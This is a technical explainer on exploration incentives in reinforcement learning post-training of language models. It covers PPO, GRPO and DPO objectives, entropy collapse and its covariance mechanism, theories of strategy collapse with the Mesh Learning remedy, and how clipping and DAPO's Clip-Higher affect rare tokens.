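# Exploration incentives in reinforcement learning for language model post-training

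## What exploration means when a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more probable. Exploration means trying actions other than those the system is already most likely to take. Some exploration is unavoidable because an action's reward is unknown until the system takes it. However, each attempt at an unpromising action uses up a try that could have gone to one that works.

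Developers have trained large language models with reinforcement learning at scale since 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In classic reinforcement learning, the system starts from random behaviour, but a language model starts with many abilities already in place, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The main problem of exploration is therefore how to reach good responses that the model could already produce but seldom does, and how to stop training from making them even rarer.

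### The training loop on one arithmetic problem

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The policy, written π_θ, is the function that maps the text so far to the probabilities of the next token, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A complete output is a response (also called a trajectory, rollout or sequence), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

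Now let the model answer the prompt four times. One response works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and arrives at 408. The other three slip somewhere and end at 398, 418 and 407. A program compares each final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct response did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one did 0.25 worse. These differences are advantages. An advantage is how much better a response, or a single token, scored than some baseline, which here is the average of the group. The training step then moves the parameters according to

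Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, A its advantage, and the last factor the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The correct response becomes more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model then draws new responses from the changed policy and the loop starts again. A run may return to the same prompts hundreds of times.

When a program can check the answer, as here, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual checks: matching a known answer, running code against tests, and testing for a constraint such as a required format. No program can grade a poem this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead has people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give scores r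 that predict their choices. The standard assumption is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The reward model's score then replaces the 1 or 0 from the checking program.

### Sampling as the source of exploration

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A robot can learn from chance events in its environment, such as a gust of wind, but a language model answering a fixed prompt without outside tools encounters only the tokens it samples.

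The update rule contains terms only for responses the model produced. Lowering the probability of a wrong response frees some probability for others, possibly including the right one, but nothing directs it toward the right one.

How often a right response turns up is a matter of simple arithmetic. If each draw is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct response among k draws is

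pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers measure what a model can do in several attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct response in 16 draws is about 15%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 1.6%, so sampling 16 responses to each of a thousand such prompts would yield a correct response for only about 16 of them. A trainer would need 693 draws per prompt to have an even chance of seeing a correct response at that rate.

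Such low rates are not unusual because, as Yang and colleagues note, the chance of drawing a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. If each step is correct 90% of the time and the model never recovers from an error, a 44-step solution succeeds about 1% of the time and a 66-step solution about 0.1%. Training therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to good responses.

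In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method whose objective appears below, groups with no success usually yield no reward signal at all. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh shows that the result depends only on the success rate p, with a correct response getting √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). With one success in 16, that is about 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure, so a rare success has a large effect when it appears. If all 16 rewards are equal, both the numerator and the standard deviation are zero. Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage is exactly zero. At p = 0.01, about 85% of groups have all rewards equal, and at p = 0.001, about 98% do.

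A prompt that the model solves 99% of the time also gives a uniform group about 85% of the time. Lambert describes a common practice for avoiding such groups, which is to sample, say, 16 responses to each prompt before training and keep only the prompts that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. At either edge of that range, about 97% of groups of 16 contain both right and wrong responses. This is a sensible use of computing power, but it avoids the exploration problem more than it solves it, because it discards the prompts on which successful exploration would teach the model most.

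The source of the responses a model trains on matters, apart from how a method weights them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares two simpler methods that show this. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws responses once from the supervised model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The online version does the same with responses from the current policy. Both give correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, but the online version keeps improving late in training, when the policy has moved well away from its starting point and the old responses no longer reflect what it can do.

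The simplest control over sampling is the temperature τ. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by τ before turning them into probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1 have 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 2, and roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at τ = 0.5. Temperature is imprecise because it applies equally at every position. More randomness in the choice of a method may lead to a better one, but after "17 × 4 =" it can only produce more wrong answers.

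### Measuring randomness and distance

Two quantities recur in almost every method that tries to influence exploration. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. In state s it is

H = −Σ_v π_θ(v | s) log π_θ(v | s)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 90–10 choice 0.33, a 99–1 choice 0.06, and a certain choice zero. Policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in the sampled responses. Training by reward often drives it towards zero, a failure known as entropy collapse, after which sampled responses hardly differ and uniform groups become the rule.

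The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E_(y∼π_θ) [ log ( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here E is the average over responses drawn from the trained policy. For a single choice between two tokens, a 90–10 policy has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from a 50–50 reference. Swapping the two gives 0.51 nats, so the direction matters. Standard RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The KL penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into text that scores well with an imperfect reward model but is otherwise bad.

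### The objectives of PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the method behind InstructGPT. It maximises

J_PPO(θ) = E_t [ min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ], with ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the token at position t, s_t is everything before it, E_t is an average over positions, and π_old is the policy that generated the responses. Trainers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch before drawing a new one, so π_θ moves away from π_old. The probability ratio ρ_t, which starts at 1, measures how much the probability of a_t has changed. Clip replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further when the advantage is positive and the ratio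 is above 1 + ε, or to lower it further when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε, which matters for rare tokens.

The advantage A_t comes from a critic, or value function, which is another large network that predicts the remaining reward from each position. PPO samples fresh responses and compares their outcomes with the critic's predictions at each token. In RLHF, it usually also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. This setup uses a lot of memory because, by Wang and colleagues' count, it holds four models at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

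GRPO dates from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath. It keeps the clipped ratio and drops the critic:

J_GRPO(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_(i,t) A_i , clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. G is the number of responses to the prompt, |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens, r_i is its reward, and ρ_(i,t) is the probability ratio of its token t. In the arithmetic example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if a wrong response had correctly found 17 × 20 = 340 before its mistake, the update would make that correct step less likely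 too.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to leave the division out because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same reward. Lambert replies that some of these are the hardest prompts, where a few samples find the answer and the signal is most valuable. If one response in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. Removing the division therefore involves a trade-off for exploration and doesn't simply correct a mistake.

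Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, works on recorded comparisons. Training minimises the loss

L_DPO(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log ( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log ( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ) ]

over a dataset of prompts x, each with a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable the response has become since the start, and β again governs how far the policy should move from the reference. At the outset the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training makes the chosen response e ≈ 2.72 times more probable and the rejected one as many times less, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.598. The formula follows from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a critic. In its original form it samples nothing during training.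 It compares two responses that are already in the dataset, relative to the reference policy, and never puts a new response of the model's own to the test.

| Method | Responses it trains on | What it compares | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | Fresh samples from a recent copy of the policy | Outcome with a critic's forecast, for each token | In use, mainly where long reasoning justifies a critic |
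| GRPO (2024) | A fresh group of samples for each prompt | Each response with the group's average | The default, together with its variants |
| DPO (2023) | Recorded pairs | Chosen response with rejected response, relative to the reference | Common for training on preferences |

These methods are the historical baselines for newer objectives, and none of them is obsolete. Yang and colleagues describe methods without a critic, especially GRPO and its variants, as the practical default in mid-2026, while recent descendants of PPO show clear gains on long chains of reasoning. According to Lambert, DPO is still widely used in leading models because it is simple, although it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Practice has also moved away from the textbook formulas. For instance, many reasoning runs omit the KL penalty. Some recent recipes also run the training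 loop many times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines nine separately trained specialist models, and DeepSeek V4 combines more than ten.

Wang and colleagues write the gradient of all three methods in the same form, as an average, over some source of responses, of a coefficient times ∇ log π_θ for each token. A method is then defined by where the responses come from, the coefficient on each token's gradient, and how it keeps the steps from growing too large. An incentive to explore has to come from one of these three choices.

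### Three things called exploration

Papers use the word "exploration" for at least three things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another. The first is random choice of tokens, which temperature controls and entropy measures. The second is variety among whole responses, meaning different ways of solving the problem. The third and most demanding is deliberate search for what is unknown, where the training procedure keeps an estimate of what the model has already tried and steers it toward what it hasn't.

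The amount of variation in a policy's tokens can be unrelated to whether it tries different strategies. Suppose one policy always solves 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, but at twenty positions in the text it picks evenly among ten interchangeable words. It can write 10²⁰ different responses, and the total entropy of its choices is about 46 nats. A second policy chooses at its first token between that method and 17 × 25 − 17, with equal probability, and after that always writes the same text for the chosen method. Its total entropy is 0.69 nats. The first policy explores far more by any token-level measure, but only the second tries both methods and so could discover that one leads to fewer errors. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of the field, arguing that most existing techniques act on tokens or other local decisions, and that a model can produce many variations on a single strategy.

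Deliberate search needs a memory or a model of what is familiar. Random sampling has neither, so it can repeat the same responses. One way to encourage new responses is to count how often similar ones have occurred and reward the rare ones. Another is to reward responses that a helper network predicts badly. Both methods need a careful definition of "new", because gibberish is also unfamiliar.

The main methods differ in whether they act on the random choice of tokens, variety among whole responses, or deliberate search. Clipping rules, in PPO and GRPO, act on token choice by limiting how far one batch can raise or lower each token's probability. Entropy bonuses do so more directly, by rewarding the policy for keeping its next-token distribution spread out. A KL penalty also works through token probabilities, and it preserves variety among whole responses only to the extent that the reference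 policy had any. Weights on whole responses, which give more credit to unlikely or unusual correct ones, aim to increase variety among responses. Rewards for success within several attempts have the same aim, because ten copies of one answer earn no more than a single copy. Only novelty bonuses are meant to produce deliberate search. DPO on a fixed dataset does none of the three during training, and any variety it learns from was already in the recorded pairs.

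## Why training by reward makes responses less varied

Policy entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, although no term in the standard objectives directly rewards certainty. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models for 2,400 gradient steps each and found that, on average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 steps. Entropy usually falls because of how a single update changes the next-token probabilities.

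### The entropy change in one update

Let z_a be the model's raw score, or logit, for token a. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). Differentiating the entropy H with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z_a = −π_a (log π_a + H)

The average log-probability under the policy is −H, so the bracket measures how far token a's log-probability lies above that average. Raising the logit of an already likely token therefore lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a rare token increases it. For small changes Δz_a in all the logits at once, the effects add up to

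ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π_a (log π_a + H) Δz_a = −Cov(log π_a, Δz_a)

where Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the policy. It is positive when the likelier tokens also gain the most.

The reward enters through Δz_a. If r_a is the expected reward after choosing token a, the expected reward at this position is J = Σ_a π_a r_a. Its derivative with respect to z_a is π_a (r_a − J), or π_a A_a. One step of size η along this gradient changes each logit by η π_a A_a, so

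ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π_a, π_a A_a) = −η Σ_a π_a² A_a (log π_a + H)

Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when rare tokens have higher advantages than likely ones. The factor π_a² gives rare tokens little effect on entropy, because the policy seldom samples them.

Cui and colleagues reach this formula through several approximations. They treat the policy as a table in which each context and token pair has its own adjustable logit, so an update in one context doesn't affect the others. They keep only first-order terms, ignore changes in which contexts the policy visits, and assume the plain policy gradient, without clipping or repeated steps on old samples. They also give a version for the natural policy gradient, which corrects for the shape of the softmax. In that version, each logit changes by ηA_a, and the factor π_a disappears from the covariance.

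A real network shares its parameters across contexts. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this in their Theorem 1:

ΔH(s) ≈ −η E_(a,a′∼π) [ A(s,a) L(s,a′) u(s,a)ᵀ u(s,a′) ]

Here s is the context, L is the log-probability minus its average, and the score vector u(s,a) is the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to all the network's parameters. The product of two score vectors measures how much a step in favour of a also raises the probability of a′. The theorem is still a first-order approximation, and it covers one step in one context on samples from the current policy.

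Their Corollary 1 assumes that the score vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, which makes the entropy change proportional to −E[A L π], as in the tabular case, if the vectors also have equal length. Orthogonality can't hold exactly, because the score vectors weighted by their tokens' probabilities always sum to zero, which is impossible for non-zero orthogonal vectors. In the tabular case the cross terms cancel for a different reason, namely that A and L both average zero. In a real network the cross terms remain and may not be small.

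### A choice between three tokens

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.80 nats. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If the most likely token earns the reward, the expected reward J is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. A step of size 1 along the exact expected gradient then changes the logits by 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The table shows the result for each possible rewarded token.

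| Rewarded token | Changes in the three logits | New probabilities | New entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.7 | +0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | 0.764, 0.154, 0.082 | 0.70 |
| The one at 0.2 | −0.14, +0.16, −0.02 | 0.647, 0.249, 0.104 | 0.86 |
| The one at 0.1 | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 | 0.83 |

The covariance formula predicts changes of −0.099, +0.066 and +0.032 nats. The exact changes are −0.102, +0.062 and +0.032 nats, so the first-order approximation is good even at this fairly large step.

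Rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by more than rewarding either of the others raises it. Suppose the model faces this 70–20–10 choice in many separate contexts and is well calibrated, so the likely token is right in 70% of them, the middle one in 20% and the rare one in 10%. Entropy then falls by an average of 0.056 nats per step. Even with worse calibration, entropy falls on average once the likely token is right about 34% of the time, provided the other two still split the remaining cases two to one.

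When an unlikely token is rewarded, entropy rises at first because the token's probability gets closer to those of the more likely tokens. If the same token keeps earning the reward, entropy falls again once that token has most of the probability.

### Why the likely token usually wins

A pretrained model's likely answers are often the right ones. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba trained for mathematics, generally gave correct responses a higher average probability per token than wrong ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between probability and reward stayed positive throughout a run on a related model. It was smaller for prompts that the model solved less often, so a high probability was a poorer sign of a high reward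 on hard prompts.

Petrenko and colleagues point out that this mechanism operates even when every update uses fresh samples from the current policy. Taking several steps on the same batch strengthens it. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs with the usual clipping range, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 nats with four.

Jin and colleagues also separated the effects of reward and punishment. The sampled token is usually a likely one, so a positive advantage concentrates the distribution and a negative one spreads it out. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, compared with 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. This is good evidence that reinforcing successes causes most of the entropy collapse in such runs.

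The range of training problems also affects entropy. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with about 17,000 problems, at 0.029 with 616 randomly chosen ones, and at 0.024 with 616 taken from a few clusters of similar problems. Clustering had a less consistent effect than the number of problems. With 5,031 problems, the clustered set left slightly more entropy than the random one.

Sampling noise may also reduce variety, even when the reward carries no information. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples and receives the same reward for every response. The average update is zero, but each batch still shifts the probabilities in a random direction. Any shift away from a 50–50 choice lowers entropy. For example, a shift to either 60–40 or 40–60 lowers it from 0.69 to 0.67 nats. Their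 theorem predicts that expected entropy falls even if every response receives a reward of −1.

The theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along every update, meaning that its curve bends downwards. For a softmax over two tokens, this holds only until the more likely token reaches a probability of about 82%. Noise can therefore help start a collapse, but this argument doesn't explain how entropy gets close to zero.

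### The fitted law between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues propose that, in runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, accuracy on held-out problems follows

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. As entropy falls, accuracy rises towards a ceiling of b − a, reached at H = 0.

The 11 base models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, and were trained on mathematics and coding tasks. The main runs sampled eight responses per prompt, discarded prompts whose responses all received the same reward, and used a clipping range of 0.2. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements in a run, and three ways of estimating advantages gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

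Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict results for the next 200. The predictions were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. A trainer could use such a forecast to stop an unpromising run early.

The law is much weaker as an explanation. Entropy falls and accuracy rises over the same training steps, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth curve whether or not the loss of entropy causes the gain. For some models, it is even hard to tell whether the curve is exponential or a straight line. Jin and colleagues measured a starting entropy of 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and as entropy H falls from that value to zero, exp(H) deviates from a straight line by at most about 5% of its total change.

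The fit also does not show that b − a limits what the model could learn under another procedure. Cui and colleagues accept that the law may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other models and with off-policy data. With Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, they try to get results that depart from the fitted curve by restraining updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, and accuracy still rose.

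### How well the covariance predicts measured entropy

Cui and colleagues tested their derivation on Qwen2.5-7B, taking one step per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. Their plotted curves for the covariance and the entropy changes show similar trends, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that the two "matched exactly". They also divided each response's log-probability by its length, so the quantity they plotted is not quite the one in the theorem.

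Jin and colleagues ran a more demanding test at the token level. They recorded the covariance with and without the extra factor π_a in five kinds of run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then computed the Spearman rank correlation between each version and the measured fall in entropy. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities tend to be high and low at the same steps. The correlations were generally small, even in the runs with one update per batch.

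They suggest that the optimiser is the cause. The derivation assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its current gradient, but language model training normally uses AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and rescales each parameter's movement separately. A step can therefore depend heavily on earlier batches. Measurement noise may also contribute, because successive batches contain different prompts, which alone makes their entropies differ.

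The two findings are compatible, because a covariance that stays positive can explain a decline over hundreds of steps without predicting which steps will bring the largest falls. But the weak correlations show that the formula doesn't accurately describe ordinary training step by step. AdamW may be the reason, but Jin and colleagues did not run the comparison with plain gradient descent that would test this.

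### From varied wording to varied strategies

Text tends to be less varied when entropy is lower. Across four settings, Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the responses. That share measures variety in wording, not in the choice of method. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) offers a theory of how a model loses whole methods, to explain why accuracy in some long RLVR runs improves for a while and then drops abruptly.

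They group responses by how training on one affects another. Let U_i be the gradient of response i's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. A step that reinforces response j moves the parameters along U_j, and to first order it changes the log-likelihood of response i by

η A_j K_ij, with K_ij = U_iᵀ U_j

If K_ij is positive, reinforcing response j also reinforces response i. Responses i and j are neighbours if K_ij is positive and, for every sampled response k, K_ik and K_jk differ by at most a set fraction of the largest K in the sample. Responses belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours. Being neighbours is not enough, because A and B can be neighbours, and B and C can be neighbours, without A and C being neighbours.

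To check that these groups correspond to recognisable methods, Huang, Xu and Li had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the method in correct solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had much more positive K values than pairs that used different methods. The 5% tolerance is strict, because two responses whose gradients are as long as any in the sample are grouped together only if the cosine between their gradients is at least 0.95. The threshold also depends on the largest gradient in the sample, so one unusual response can change how the others are grouped.

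Theorem 1 states that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy, with high probability, as long as accuracy remains above zero and below one. The proof treats strategies as competitors whose shares grow at different rates. It assumes large training and test sets drawn from the same distribution, plain gradient descent, a sampling policy refreshed at every step, and the ordering

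η ≪ ε < 1 ≪ |y| ≪ 1/η ≪ |y|³

where η is the learning rate, ε the clipping range and |y| the response length in tokens. Concentration should occur within far fewer steps than a response has tokens, and last until step 1/η.

Under Theorem 2, the number of usable strategies must be at least on the order of m N^(P − γ), where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with, N is the number of test problems, P is the accuracy, and γ is the chance that an answer to one problem is also the right answer to another. The theorem applies when γ is small and every strategy starts with a reasonable share of the probability. Huang, Xu and Li argue that training eventually pushes the number of strategies below this limit, so accuracy collapses.

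For an early warning they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). It replaces U_i with v_i, the gradient of the response's log-likelihood with respect to the logits, which is much cheaper to obtain:

MEI = ‖Σ_i v_i‖² / Σ_i ‖v_i‖²

The index is 1 if the responses' gradients are at right angles and equals the number of responses if all the gradients are the same. The alarm level is 1.013, three standard deviations above the values in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. For 16 responses with gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0009 between gradients. In the GRPO run shown, the index crossed the alarm level early in training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. The index may therefore be a useful sign that something has changed, but it is little help in predicting how soon accuracy will fall.

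### Whether the assumptions fit ordinary runs

The theorem's ordering of magnitudes is realistic for long answers. Jin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the ordering is 10⁻⁶ ≪ 0.2 < 1 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 10⁶ ≪ 10⁹, and the gaps are wide where the theorem requires it. At 150 tokens |y|³ is only about 3.4 times 1/η, so the theorem doesn't cover short answers.

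A bigger problem is the optimiser. The proof moves the parameters by η times the gradient, whereas Jin and colleagues, like most trainers, used AdamW. With a gradient of length 1 and η = 10⁻⁶, plain gradient descent moves the whole parameter vector by 10⁻⁶. AdamW can move each parameter by about η regardless of the size of its gradient, so a vector of seven billion parameters can move by roughly 0.08. Comparing η with the response length therefore means something different under AdamW. Many runs also take several steps per batch, which breaks the proof's assumption that the sampling policy is refreshed after each step.

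One lemma in the proof, that the length of U_i grows in proportion to the number of tokens, seems doubtful even for gradient descent. Its lower bound comes from the smallest ratio of length to token count over a finite stretch of training. This minimum is positive but may be arbitrarily small, so it doesn't establish the growth rate. For responses sampled from the policy, the contributions of different tokens are uncorrelated, so the typical length of U_i should grow more like the square root of the token count, which at 1,000 tokens is a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000.

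The argument that losing strategies lowers accuracy is also incomplete. With m = 4 (the paper's conservative estimate for mathematics problems), N = 1,000, an accuracy of 50% and γ = 0, the formula gives a minimum of about 126 strategies, before an unspecified constant is applied. If the total counts each problem's strategies separately, as the notation suggests, keeping one strategy per problem would give 1,000, well above that minimum. Huang, Xu and Li also argue that collapse would remove about log m nats of entropy, while the theory permits only a loss of smaller order than log m. This comparison is asymptotic, so it carries little weight when m is 4.

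Huang, Xu and Li saw abrupt collapses in two model families and under five training recipes, including two with divergence penalties. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the reward gap between strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's weight. However, the 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained with no penalty and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ reached a plateau and stayed there. Huang, Xu and Li expect occasional exceptions, but these runs suggest that plateaus are common too. The theory is a plausible account of how strategies compete, but it is not yet a proof that ordinary training must end in collapse.

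### Mesh Learning

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, starts before training, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. During training, the model produces a separate group of responses for each description. When used after training, it receives no descriptions and proposes a method itself.

The other part is a penalty on uneven growth. For each strategy, the trainer averages the log-likelihood of its correct responses and subtracts the same average under the reference policy to get a growth score g_i. A softmax turns the m scores into shares p_i, and the penalty is the KL divergence from equal shares to these. Its derivative with respect to g_i is p_i − 1/m. If one of four strategies has grown by one nat more than the others, its share is 0.475 and theirs are 0.175 each. The penalty then pushes its score down with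 strength 0.225 and each of the others up with strength 0.075. Growth shared by all four strategies incurs no penalty.

On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary baseline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 10.0% to 13.3%. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning improved from 23.0% to 34.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Qwen3-4B improved from 52.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The advantage was larger when the model had many attempts. With 128 samples per problem, the share of AIME 2026 problems Qwen3-4B solved was 32.6 percentage points higher than with the baselines.

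The method descriptions alone explain little of this gain. GRPO with the same descriptions but no balancing penalty stayed at 43.3% on AIME 2026, which suggests that the gain comes from the penalty or from its combination with the descriptions. But the exam has only 30 problems. With four attempts at each, the 13.4-point improvement is 16 more correct answers out of 120. On the larger MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 86.8%, 2.5 points above the best ordinary baseline and 1.5 points above GSPO with the same method descriptions.

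## How clipping in PPO and GRPO shapes exploration

Clipping keeps training stable when a trainer takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. It also affects how fast policy entropy falls, because the limits on the probability ratio mostly affect rare tokens. The upper limit restricts how much training raises the probability of rare tokens in successful responses, and the lower limit restricts how much it reduces the probability of rare tokens in failed ones.

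### The clipped objective for positive and negative advantages

For a single token with probability ratio ρ and advantage A, the clipped objective of PPO and GRPO simplifies to

A · min(ρ, 1 + ε) if A > 0

A · max(ρ, 1 − ε) if A < 0

The objective is flat past the limit, so the token contributes no gradient there. Each limit works in only one direction. If updates on other tokens have pulled a rewarded token's ratio down to 0.5, the gradient still pushes it back up. A penalised token whose ratio has risen to 3 also keeps its gradient, with three times the usual weight.

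Every probability ratio is 1 right after sampling, so clipping has no effect until the second gradient step on the same batch.

### Why the upper limit holds back rare tokens

With the usual ε of 0.2, a rewarded token at probability 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. For a rewarded token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so clipping never takes effect, and the same is true of any that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap on a token's absolute gain is ε times its old probability, so the likelier of two clipped tokens can gain more.

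Tokens also differ in how far their logits must rise before clipping removes their gradient. The table shows this rise with all other logits fixed.

| Old probability | Upper limit at ε = 0.2 | Rise in logit needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | No rise is enough |

If each batch raised a useful token's probability exactly to the clipping limit, the probability would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. The policy would also have to sample the token in every batch, and at a probability of 0.01, even 16 draws usually don't include it.

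The lower limit also affects rare tokens first, but it helps preserve them. A penalised token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit of 0.008 after its logit falls by 0.23, whereas a token at 0.9 needs a fall of 1.25 to reach 0.72. The penalty stops below the limit, so one batch is less likely to push a rare token's probability close to zero.

### The raised upper limit in DAPO

*DAPO* (2025) reports entropy collapse in initial PPO and GRPO runs. The tokens that reached the upper limit in those runs had an average probability below 0.2, as the argument above predicts. The paper proposes Clip-Higher, which gives the two limits separate values, ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28. A rewarded token at 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch and reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens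 to zero.

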